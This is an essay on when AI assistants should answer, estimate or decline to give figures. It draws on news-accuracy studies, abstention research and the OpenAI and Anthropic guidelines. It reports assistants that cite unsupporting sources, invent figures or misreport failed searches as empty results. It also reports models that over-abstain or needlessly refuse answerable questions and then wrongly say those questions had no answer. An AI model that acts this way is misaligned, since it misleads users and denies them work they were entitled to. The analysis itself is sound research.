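The largest recent study of sourcing by AI assistants, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with 22 news organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the organisations put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

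They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited source didn't support, answers with no sources, and unverifiable statements about sources.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
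| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) leads with the 45% figure, but Gemini accounts for much of that. The other three assistants had significant problems in about 34% of their answers and significant sourcing problems in about 18%. Those rates are still high, but they suggest that much of the sourcing problem came from the way Gemini handled links.

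When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper. The video contained none of the information in the answer, and the Radio France programme that Gemini had quoted was satire.

Two of the shared questions asked for a number. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, assistants gave answers with significant problems other than sourcing 47% of the time, compared with 9% when asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll keeps changing after a disaster, while the number of host countries was settled years earlier. This fits Full Fact's finding that assistants struggle with figures that have changed.

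The 31% counts whole answers, so it can't be read as citation precision or recall. If answers make ten claims each, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of having proper support, about 40% of the answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. The journalists counted only significant problems, so the comparison isn't exact, but a fairly high rate of flawed answers can occur even when the rate of flawed citations is low.

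The results have other limitations. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have led assistants to credit a broadcaster for material from elsewhere. The journalists weren't neutral judges, because they worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content. The models are more than a year old. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its earlier study.

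However, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first study.

The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the study lists types of sourcing error, including wrong credit for secondary or syndicated material. Statistics are especially prone to this error. For example, a newspaper prints an unemployment rate from a statistical agency, and an assistant cites the newspaper instead of the agency. The number may be right, but the reader is one step further from the definition and any later correction.

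In May 2026 the startup Forum AI announced the results of a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 questions. It said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model. Experts helped build the model, but outsiders would need to check a sample of the grades before relying on the finding. Longer, more detailed answers also contain more claims that could be wrong, which might explain part of the pattern.

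### Matching each number to a cell

The last step is to compare the finished sentence with the record, and a program can do some of this.

1. The program finds every number in the answer.
2. It converts the numbers to a common form, so that "£612,000" in the answer matches "612" under the heading "£ thousand".
3. It looks for each number in the record, allowing for rounding.
4. For a derived figure, it reruns the stored calculation and checks that the inputs are in the record.
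5. It flags any number that it can't match or recalculate.

This is fast, and it catches many invented and miscopied figures. It also has large gaps, as these sentences about the museum illustrate.

| Sentence | What the program finds | Is the sentence right? |
|---|---|---|
| The museum had 42,810 visitors in 2025. | No match | No, two digits are swapped |
| The museum had 44,900 visitors in 2025. | A match | No, that is the 2024 count |
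| In 2025, 31,640 people visited. | A match | No, that is the number of tickets sold |
| Attendance rose by 7.4% in 2025. | No match, unless the system kept the calculation | Yes |
| Attendance has doubled since 2023. | No number to check except the year | No, it rose by 16.7% |

The program catches only the first of the four errors. Without the stored calculation, it also flags the one correct sentence. False alarms matter because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. The program that looked for fabricated amounts in financial summaries also flagged some amounts that the model had copied correctly.

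Small numbers often match by chance. If a long report contains 180 of the 900 three-digit numbers, a random three-digit number has a 20% chance of appearing in it. If the report contains 180 different five-digit numbers, the chance for a random five-digit number is only 0.2%. A match for "48,210" is therefore much better evidence than a match for "210", and a match for "7%" is almost no evidence in a report full of percentages.

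A stricter program requires the model to name the cell for each number, then compares the row and column headings with the sentence. It would reject 44,900 because the row is for 2024. It could also reject the ticket figure, but only if it can distinguish "people visited" from "tickets sold". Simple rules will miss many differences in wording like this. A second language model can compare the meanings, although it will also make some mistakes. Claims such as "doubled", "most" and "for the first time" need the same check, because they can be false even if every digit is right. In the DataGemma tests, Gemini was much less reliable at drawing conclusions than at copying figures.

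Both wrong figures in Full Fact's test could pass a simple number check. For the small boats, 14,526 and 2,316 were reported figures, and their difference is 12,210. Only comparing the dates would reveal the extra day. The £8.86 rate would match an old page exactly, with the right unit and definition. To catch that error, the program would have to search for a newer rate from the same publisher, though nothing in the sentence or on the old page suggests that one exists.

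## Whether to answer, estimate or decline, and what to say

When the records don't contain a figure, an assistant can state a number as fact anyway, give a labelled estimate, or say that the figure is missing. The choice depends on how users will interpret a number and how much a wrong one would harm them.

### The argument for declining

The case for declining runs as follows:

1. Someone who states a specific figure as fact leads the listener to think there is a basis for it.
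2. Without a record or reliable knowledge, a model has no basis for the figure.
3. The listener can't tell from the reply that the basis is missing.
4. So the model should say that the data don't answer the question.

The idea that a statement implies a basis comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes not saying things without adequate evidence. Someone who hears "48,210 visitors" can therefore assume that the speaker has evidence for that number. Grice added that people expect as much information as they need, and that the two expectations can conflict. In his example, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is too vague to be much use, but the listener understands that the speaker can't be more precise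 without going beyond the evidence.

Timothy Williamson defended a stricter rule in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), that you should assert only what you know. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair response to a plain statement. It also fits how people talk about lotteries. Your ticket in a draw with a million entries will almost certainly lose, but a friend who says "Your ticket didn't win" sounds as if they have seen the result, and you could reasonably complain if they were only going by the odds.

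Other philosophers prefer weaker rules, under which a speaker needs only good reasons for a claim. An invented figure breaks these rules too, because a model with no record of the museum's 2008 attendance has no good reason to say 31,400 instead of 29,700. The argument doesn't depend on whether a language model can know or assert anything, which is disputed, because it is about what the user will conclude from the reply.

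Users sometimes ask for invented figures. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user writing satire who asks for made-up government statistics. The model rightly supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3%, which misleads nobody because the user asked for fiction.

For ordinary questions, the premises show that the model shouldn't state the figure as fact. They give less support to the conclusion that it should report the gap, because it could also avoid stating the figure by changing the subject. The model should report the gap because the user asked for the figure, and knowing that the record lacks it saves them from searching the record again. The argument also allows an estimate, as long as the user can see that it is one.

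### Four objections

People who ask for a number often want only a rough idea. Someone deciding how many return bins to buy for the library would rather hear "about 63,000 visits" than that a cell is blank. This is a good reason to give an estimate instead of saying nothing, as long as the assistant doesn't present a guess as a fact. A user who asks for a guess will know that the answer is one, but the assistant should still round it, since "62,840" looks like a count.

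A model may also know the figure from training. OpenAI illustrates this with MD5 hashes, 32-character strings that a program computes from text. The hash of "hello" is common on the web, so the model should give it, and OpenAI treats adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor flaw. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, so the model should say that it isn't sure and suggest a tool that can compute it. A model needs no record to say that a leap year has 366 days, and declining to answer would be over-abstention. A small library's attendance is more like the hash of "gremlin", so the model should say that it isn't sure and suggest where to find the figure.

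So this objection holds for stable facts that many texts repeat. For other facts, it holds only if the model can tell which ones it has learned reliably, and the invented birthdays show that it sometimes can't. Even when the model is right, the user has no record to check.

The third objection is that an assistant that keeps refusing is useless, and may do harm if its users switch to one that guesses. This is a real risk. In UNICEF's test, hedging was the main reason that most answers contained no usable number. But Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the opposite problem in an Open Data Institute study, which used more than 22,000 prompts about British government services. Models including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash rarely indicated that they lacked an answer. They attempted every query, even when their responses were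 incomplete or wrong.

The two studies addressed different questions, so they don't show which problem is more common. But they suggest that counting refusals isn't enough to judge an assistant. If it declines only when the records lack the answer, the user misses only unsupported numbers.

Users have some responsibility for checking figures, especially if they publish them or put them to a vote, but an invented figure is unusually hard to check. A user can check a cited figure by opening one page, but without a citation they have to search for a record that may not exist, and failing to find it proves little. The assistant often has better information, because its own search results show that it found nothing useful.

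People also don't check as much as this objection assumes. According to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and quoted in Computer Weekly, people follow bad advice from automated systems because they miss signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. In the Open Data Institute's study, one model's reply included the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Nothing in the reply indicated the error, so a parent who believed it could spend money on a legal process they didn't need.

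### What makes an estimate honest

A *labelled estimate* is a figure that the assistant presents as an estimate, with its method, inputs and range. It can often satisfy a user who wants a number without misleading them about where it came from.

The library's 2023 total is a good candidate for an estimate because only East's count is missing. Adding the midpoint of East's 2022 and 2024 counts, 19,100, to North's 43,900 visits gives 63,000. If East's 2023 count was between those two counts, the total was between 62,400 and 63,600.

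That range is narrow because it assumes that few people went to East instead while South was closed in 2023, which could be wrong. South averaged 26,550 visits in the years on either side, and if a quarter of those visits had moved to East, the total would have been about 69,600. North's figures gave little sign of people switching branches, but East may have been different. A user who knows the town may be able to judge this better than the assistant, so the assistant should state the assumption as well as the range.

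Some questions don't suit an estimate. A Kingsland resident who wants to know the inspection fee needs the amount the city charges, not the typical fee in similar towns. The assistant could estimate the museum's 2008 attendance from later counts, but it would have to assume that attendance followed the same trend before the counts began. It would probably be more useful to say that the counts begin in 2010 and give the first one.

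The label on an estimate can also get lost when a user copies "63,000" into a grant application and leaves out the sentence explaining that it is an estimate. Rounding helps a little, because a reader who sees only "63,000" may still suspect that it is approximate, but an assistant helping to write the application should keep the word "estimated" next to the number.

### When an answer is worth the risk

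Whether to answer also depends on how likely the model is to be right. Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which they base on a *confidence threshold* t, the probability of being right above which answering is better than abstaining. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

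If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is more than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p). Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

The table shows the expected score for three thresholds and three levels of confidence.

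| Threshold t | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

At 80% confidence, the model should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third. (The September 2025 PDF gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. This must be a slip, because the formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

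A threshold of 0 means no penalty, so the model should always guess, as on most benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues give India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples of exams that do penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, the threshold is 0.2, so a blind guess among five options neither gains nor loses points on average.

Even a mild penalty for wrong answers would change how models rank on existing tests. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got more questions right than GPT-5-mini by guessing at almost all of them. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would score −56.2 points per 100 questions, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would beat both with a score of 0. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models weren't told about a penalty and might have declined more often if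 they had been.

For figures, the model's confidence depends on how precise its answer is. It may have almost no chance of giving the exact number of visits to East in 2023, but a good chance of being right that there were between 15,000 and 25,000. A model can therefore often get above the confidence threshold by giving a range instead of abstaining. The range must still be narrow enough to be useful. "Between 0 and 10 million" is almost certainly true, but it doesn't meet Grice's expectation that an answer give enough information.

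Williamson's lottery example raises a different problem, which is that an answer can meet the threshold for being worth giving and may still need a warning. If t is 0.9, a model that is 92% confident should answer, but it will be wrong in 8% of such cases.

### Who should set the threshold

Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty for a mistake might ideally reflect the real harm it does, but this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the people using it. For tests, they suggest stating a confidence threshold in the instructions, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. If the threshold is hidden, no model can do best at all of them unless it is always right.

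In real use, a threshold can come from costs and benefits. Suppose a right answer is worth B to the user and a wrong one costs them C, both compared with getting no answer. Answering is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives:

t = C / (B + C)

Two people could ask for the same number and have different values of t. Someone settling a friendly argument might gain about as much from a right figure as they would lose from a wrong one, so t is 0.5. For someone filling in a grant application, a right figure might save £20 worth of time and a wrong one might take £180 worth of time to correct, so t is 0.9.

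The threshold also rises if abstaining is useful to the user. In the test version, "I don't know" scores 0, but a reply that also says who holds the figure might be worth 0.4 points. With a penalty of 1, answering is then better only if p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

Users know best what they need the figure for, but they rarely say. The business that builds an application knows roughly who will use it and can require more confidence before the assistant gives, for example, a drug dose. The company that trains the model has to choose a default threshold for everyone else. Neither company suffers most of the harm when a user relies on a wrong number, and a confident answer makes their product look good, so both have a reason to set the threshold too low.

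A sensible arrangement would have the model's developer publish a default standard of evidence for giving a figure, and let businesses raise it where mistakes do more harm. Users could ask for a rougher answer, which the assistant would label as rough. This still doesn't protect a third party who later sees the number without the label.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes but doesn't set a numerical threshold. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

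OpenAI's ranking of outcomes doesn't determine when a model should abstain, because that also depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value. Suppose a confident correct answer is worth 1 point, a hedged correct answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1, and a confident wrong answer −3. With these made-up values, the model should abstain when it is less than 56% confident, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer plainly above 91%. With a larger penalty for hedged mistakes, it would abstain more often while still following OpenAI's ranking.

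OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does. The more uncertain the model is and the more harm a mistake could do, the more clearly it should express that uncertainty. A model that isn't confident enough should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. If the uncertain detail isn't essential, the model should leave it out. OpenAI also counts needless refusals as failures, such as replying "This question is too hard for me" to a difficult mathematics problem without trying to solve it.

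OpenAI asks its models to give uncertain numbers as round figures, with words such as "about", and to use ranges where appropriate. If a user asks how many species of large animals went extinct in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is not. By default, the model should express doubt in ordinary language and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. This makes replies easier to read, but a phrase such as "I think" could mean anything from 55% to 95% confidence.

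Another example fits this advice less well. When asked for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web. The approved reply gives "approximately 6,972,807", citing the website Worldometer and United Nations data, but seven exact digits after "approximately" are hard to reconcile with the advice about round numbers. The rejected reply says that the population is "currently 6,109,644, according to the 2022 national census". OpenAI rejects it because the information is probably out of date, which is a fair criticism of the word "currently". Without that word, the census figure would be a good answer to a slightly different question, with a date and an official source.

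OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". It also removed guidance that OpenAI considered outdated for newer models, so some of the wording from October 2025 may have changed.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has and to acknowledge when it doesn't know something. It also tells Claude not to create false impressions, including through statements that are technically true but imply something false. Reporting 43,900 as the number of visits recorded in 2023 without mentioning the blank cell would be an example. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns against needless caveats and vague answers.

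The two companies agree on most of this. OpenAI gives more specific advice about numbers, which makes it easier to tell whether a model follows it. Anthropic relies more on general principles, which cover cases nobody wrote an example for but leave more to the model's judgement.

Neither document proves how a model behaves. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its models don't yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced a set of tests to measure how well they reflect it.

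### Three replies about one blank cell

Suppose a user asks how many visits the library's three branches had in 2023. An assistant might decline with a single sentence:

> I don't have that information.

This is honest, but it leaves out what the table does contain. The user can't tell whether the assistant searched, whether the library has any figures, or whether rewording the question would help.

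An assistant that invents the missing part might reply:

> The library's three branches had 62,840 visits in 2023.

The figure of 62,840 in this answer implies that East had 18,940 visits, which nobody recorded. It sounds like the better answer and may be close to the truth, but if the user puts the number in a report, no one will be able to find its source.

A good reply could be:

> The three branches had at least 43,900 visits in 2023. That is North's count. South was closed, and the table of visits by branch for 2022 to 2024, the only document I checked, has no 2023 figure for East. I estimate the total at about 63,000, using the average of East's visits in 2022 and 2024. The total would be between 62,400 and 63,600 if East's count fell between those two years' counts, but my estimate could be further off if South's closure sent more people to East. The library may be able to tell you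 whether it has a count for East.

The assistant starts with the most exact statement the table supports. It then says what is missing and where it looked, so the user knows another document might have the answer. It gives the estimate after the recorded figure, in a separate sentence, so the user is less likely to mistake it for a count. It ends by saying only that the library may have the figure, because the table doesn't show why the cell is blank.

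It's also rather long. According to Computer Weekly, the Open Data Institute found that chatbots often buried key facts in lengthy responses. Many users would be happy with a shorter version:

> The total is at least 43,900. East's count is missing from the table, but I estimate about 63,000 with East included, based on its visits in 2022 and 2024.

The assistant can give the rest if the user asks. But if the user says the number is for a grant application, the full version is safer, and the assistant should suggest that the user contact the library before submitting the application.

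### Whether people notice the doubt

A warning is useful only if it changes what people do. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions. Some could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which expressed doubt in different ways or not at all.

When the system's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people were less likely to agree with them and gave more accurate answers themselves. Their accuracy seemed to improve because they relied less on the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some of them. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

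This suggests that an assistant should write "I estimate" rather than "estimates suggest", which also makes clear who produced the number. However, the experiment wasn't about missing figures, and people may be more careful with a medical question than with one about library visits. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would keep noticing the warnings after months of use.

Hedges probably wouldn't help users if the assistant hedged everything. Suppose an assistant gives 100 figures, of which 20 are wrong, and hedges 25, including 15 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only the hedged figures will find three-quarters of the mistakes with a quarter of the work. If the assistant hedges all 100, the user has to check every figure or ignore the hedges.

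### Giving the reason for declining

A reason for declining a request can help another program as well as a person. In *EARS*, a study of Shopify's assistant for online merchants, Xie and colleagues trained models to explain why they couldn't carry out a request. A coordinating model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the merchant's message and passes the task to one of several smaller models. The study covered two of these, one that finds groups of customers and one that answers questions about the shop's performance, such as last month's conversion rate.

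Before the training, the smaller models often tried to carry out requests they couldn't handle. For example, a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, but the system doesn't allow searches by gender or age, for privacy and compliance reasons. The model instead searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant told the merchant that it had found no such customers. The merchant could easily have concluded that the shop had no male customers in that age range, although the system had no way to check.

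After the training, the smaller model returned the label "Missing Capability" and a short note that gender and age filters were unavailable. The coordinating model could then explain this to the merchant and suggest groups it could find, such as customers in a particular location. In other cases it could request a missing detail or send the task to another model. A bare refusal wouldn't give the coordinating model enough information to choose among these responses.

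The training data had 13,853 examples, including 1,086 in which the right response was to abstain. Xie and colleagues used four commercial models to label real requests and accepted an abstention label only if all four agreed. They compared the trained models with the original models and with a version that was only given instructions explaining the types of abstention. The table gives the share of responses that passed automatic grading.

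| Measure | Original models | Instructions only | Trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 68.5% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Customer groups: meaning correct | 61.9% | 65.8% | 82.7% |
| Shop performance: meaning correct | 75.1% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

All of the improvement in meaning came from the model that finds groups of customers, where 23.8% of the test requests called for abstention. The share was below 2% for the model that answers questions about shop performance, so that model had little to gain. It is closer to an assistant answering questions about figures, and a library with many blank cells would test it better. It's still encouraging that learning to abstain didn't make the model worse at ordinary questions.

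GPT-5 graded meaning and was also one of the four models that labelled the training data, although with different instructions. Human ratings make the result more convincing. Outside experts rated 84% of the new system's responses to 2,000 real requests from June 2026 as successful, compared with 71.5% for the existing system. When the new models abstained, the experts agreed 93% of the time. But the models abstained in only 70% of the cases where the experts thought they should.

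The study doesn't include a version trained to decline without giving a reason, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations and how much from declining.

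## Making a system abstain when it should

Shopify could retrain the models in its assistant, but many businesses build on a commercial model they can't change. They can still give it instructions, check how reliable each answer is, and add rules to the software around it.

### Instructions

The simplest method is to add an instruction to the model's input, such as "Use only the supplied records. If they don't contain the figure, say so." This makes clear that declining is acceptable. However, the model can still give a number that it remembers from training or invents, and the instruction doesn't help it detect a blank cell.

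The effects of such instructions vary widely. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers added the instruction "Answer only if you are confident. Otherwise, say 'I am not sure.'" The models still abstained about 10% of the time or less on three of four sets of unanswerable mathematics problems. On the fourth, abstention rose from 0.5% to 12.2%.

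A more strongly worded instruction can have a larger effect. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about images and documents, reports that an extreme instruction to abstain raised a score on unanswerable questions from 1% to 41%.

Worked examples can also help a model abstain. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, gave five of them, one unanswerable, to three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The table gives the share of questions each model declined with and without the examples.

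| Model size (parameters) | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.4% → 59.2% | 18.8% → 23.2% |
| 7 billion | 47.2% → 45.9% | 12.7% → 12.5% |
| 32 billion | 56.9% → 66.2% | 11.5% → 15.0% |

The same examples greatly changed the smallest model's behaviour but had no effect on the middle one's refusal rate, so developers need to test an instruction on the model that will use it. They also need to test it on answerable questions, because in PremiseSQL, telling models that every question was flawed made them reject nearly half of the good ones.

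### When "Unknown" is on the menu

Giving a model a way to abstain can make it decline questions that have an answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,000 logic questions in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, and have since updated the paper with newer models. Each question gave premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion was true or false. Half the conclusions were true and half were false, so "Unknown" was never the right answer.

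The researchers put the questions to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with and without "Unknown" as a third option. When they could choose "Unknown", the models did so 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the harder of the two datasets fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding "Unknown" to 2,000 multiple-choice questions that already had four options made little difference.

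They then replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often, and one described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers the abstentions, whatever it is called. This makes sense, because a third answer to a true-or-false question can hardly mean anything except "neither".

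When the researchers removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions the models had declined, about 66% of the answers were right. They take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But random guessing would get 50%, and a model that knew 32% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 66%. At that accuracy, a model should answer if the confidence threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.75.

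The models' explanations are more worrying. In at least 94.6% of cases, when asked why they had abstained, they chose the explanation that the question had no answer. A user who believed this about a figure would stop looking for a record that exists.

None of these questions asks for a figure, but "Did the museum have more than 45,000 visitors in 2025?" has a similar form. If a developer adds "not in the record" to the permitted answers, some users may get that reply even when the record contains the answer.

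### Measuring confidence

An instruction leaves the decision to the model. Alternatively, software can give each answer a confidence score and withhold those that score too low.

The simplest score is the product of the *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text in the answer. If the model generates 48,210 as "48", "," and "210", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.8, the product is 0.71. Calculating this score takes almost no extra computation, but some commercial services don't provide the probabilities. The score also measures how likely the wording is, not whether the statement is true. A model that copies 44,900 from the wrong row may give those digits a very high probability because they are in its input.

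Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. When Kalai and colleagues withheld GPT-5's answer if two attempts disagreed, its wrong answers fell by about two-thirds. Ten attempts take roughly ten times as much compute as one, and repeating the question doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning before comparing them. "44,100 visits" and "North had 44,100" then count as the same answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is:

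H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If all ten answers fall into one group, H is 0. Suppose a model is asked for East's 2023 visits ten times and answers 19,100 four times, 18,900 three times, 19,400 twice and 20,000 once. H is then 1.28, which suggests that the model has no firm basis for any of these figures.

Figures are tricky to group. If the program treated numbers within 10% of each other as the same, all ten answers would form one group and H would be 0. H would also be 0 if the model gave the midpoint of the 2022 and 2024 counts, 19,100, in all ten answers, even though that number did not come from a count.

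A *separate checker* avoids this problem by examining the record. It can be a second model that judges whether the record is sufficient, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels 93% of the time. This requires another model call, and two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* found that having models check each other's work greatly improved abstention but lowered accuracy, and no arrangement it tested avoided that trade-off.

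### Choosing a cut-off

A confidence score is useful only with a cut-off, which a developer can set using held-out questions (ones that played no part in building the system). Suppose the library's developer writes 200 held-out questions, some of which the records don't answer. The assistant attempts each question ten times, and its score for that question is the number of attempts that give the most common answer. Any figure it gives for an unanswerable question counts as wrong.

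The table shows what would happen at different cut-offs. The last two columns show scores with 1 point added for a right answer and either 1 or 9 subtracted for a wrong one.

| Minimum agreement | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 78 | 2 | 76 | 60 |
| 9 of 10 | 115 | 5 | 110 | 70 |
| 8 of 10 | 139 | 11 | 128 | 40 |
| 7 of 10 | 151 | 19 | 132 | −20 |
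| No minimum | 160 | 40 | 120 | −200 |

With a penalty of 1 (a confidence threshold of 0.5), the best cut-off is 7. With a penalty of 9 (a threshold of 0.9), the best cut-off is 9. At that cut-off, the assistant withholds 45 right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones.

A developer who wants answers to be at least 90% reliable has to apply that threshold to the answers just above the cut-off, not to the average of all of them. At a cut-off of 8, 139 of the 150 answers are right, or 92.7%. But only 24 of the 30 answers added by lowering the cut-off from 9 to 8 are right, or 80%. The other 120 are reliable enough to keep the average above 90%.

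Two hundred questions are also too few for a firm decision. Three of the 40 questions with agreement of exactly 9 had wrong answers, which is consistent with a true error rate from about 2% to 20%. After choosing a cut-off, the developer should measure its results on new questions, because a cut-off usually performs slightly better on the questions used to choose it.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

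*Conformal prediction* is a way to set a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. In their early-stopping study, Xie and colleagues use it to interrupt a reasoning model working on a question with missing information. The cut-off applies to a score based on how often phrases such as "impossible to determine" appear in the model's reasoning.

To set the cut-off, a developer calculates the score for n answerable questions and chooses α, the share of such questions that the system may interrupt by mistake. The cut-off is the kth smallest score, where:

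k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 questions and an α of 5%, k is 95. If the next answerable question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 scores is therefore at most 5%.

This guarantee is an average over all answerable questions. The assistant could interrupt 1% of questions about visits and 30% of the rarer ones about income and still meet it. The guarantee also limits only needless interruptions, not missed unanswerable questions or wrong answers. A developer could limit invented answers in the same way with a sample of unanswerable questions, but Xie and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every way users' questions will be faulty.

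The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble those used to set the cut-offs. Xie and colleagues set their cut-offs on school mathematics problems, then tested them on similar problems and on two less similar sets. The table gives the share of answerable problems that each method interrupted.

| Signal | Similar problems | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning | 4.5% | 20.7% | 12.9% |
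| Confidence score | 5.1% | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Entropy | 4.8% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Phrases expressing uncertainty | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The phrases worked best and also caught 71% to 75% of the unanswerable problems in these three sets. A detector that reads a model's internal values did worse. With Qwen3-14B, it interrupted 6% of similar answerable problems and about 40% of the answerable problems in the other two sets. The MiP set has only 52 problems, but the failures on MMLU suggest that a library should recalibrate its assistant before adding a new dataset, such as one on spending.

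### Training on "I don't know"

Developers with access to a model's weights can train it to abstain, for example by fine-tuning it on questions where the right response is "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) created a version of this to compare with their own method. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, attempt each training question 256 times, and changed the training answer to "I don't know" if every attempt was wrong.

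After fine-tuning, the model's wrong answers on CRAG, a set of factual questions, fell from 43.5% to 33.1% when search results were supplied, with almost no loss of right ones. But the model had not learned when to say "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, while the original model had got 83.0% right.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same problem. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included about 23,000 unanswerable problems. It was better at abstaining than a model trained by their own method, but it got 76.7% of answerable questions right, compared with 85.2% for the model trained by their method.

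### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wei and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

TruthRL scores an abstention above a wrong answer and below a right one, which encourages the model to abstain mainly on questions it keeps getting wrong. If the program instead gave −1 to everything except right answers, a wrong attempt and an abstention would tie, and training would favour neither.

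These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, again with search results. Responses not counted as right or wrong are abstentions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with two scores | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
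| TruthRL, with three scores | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

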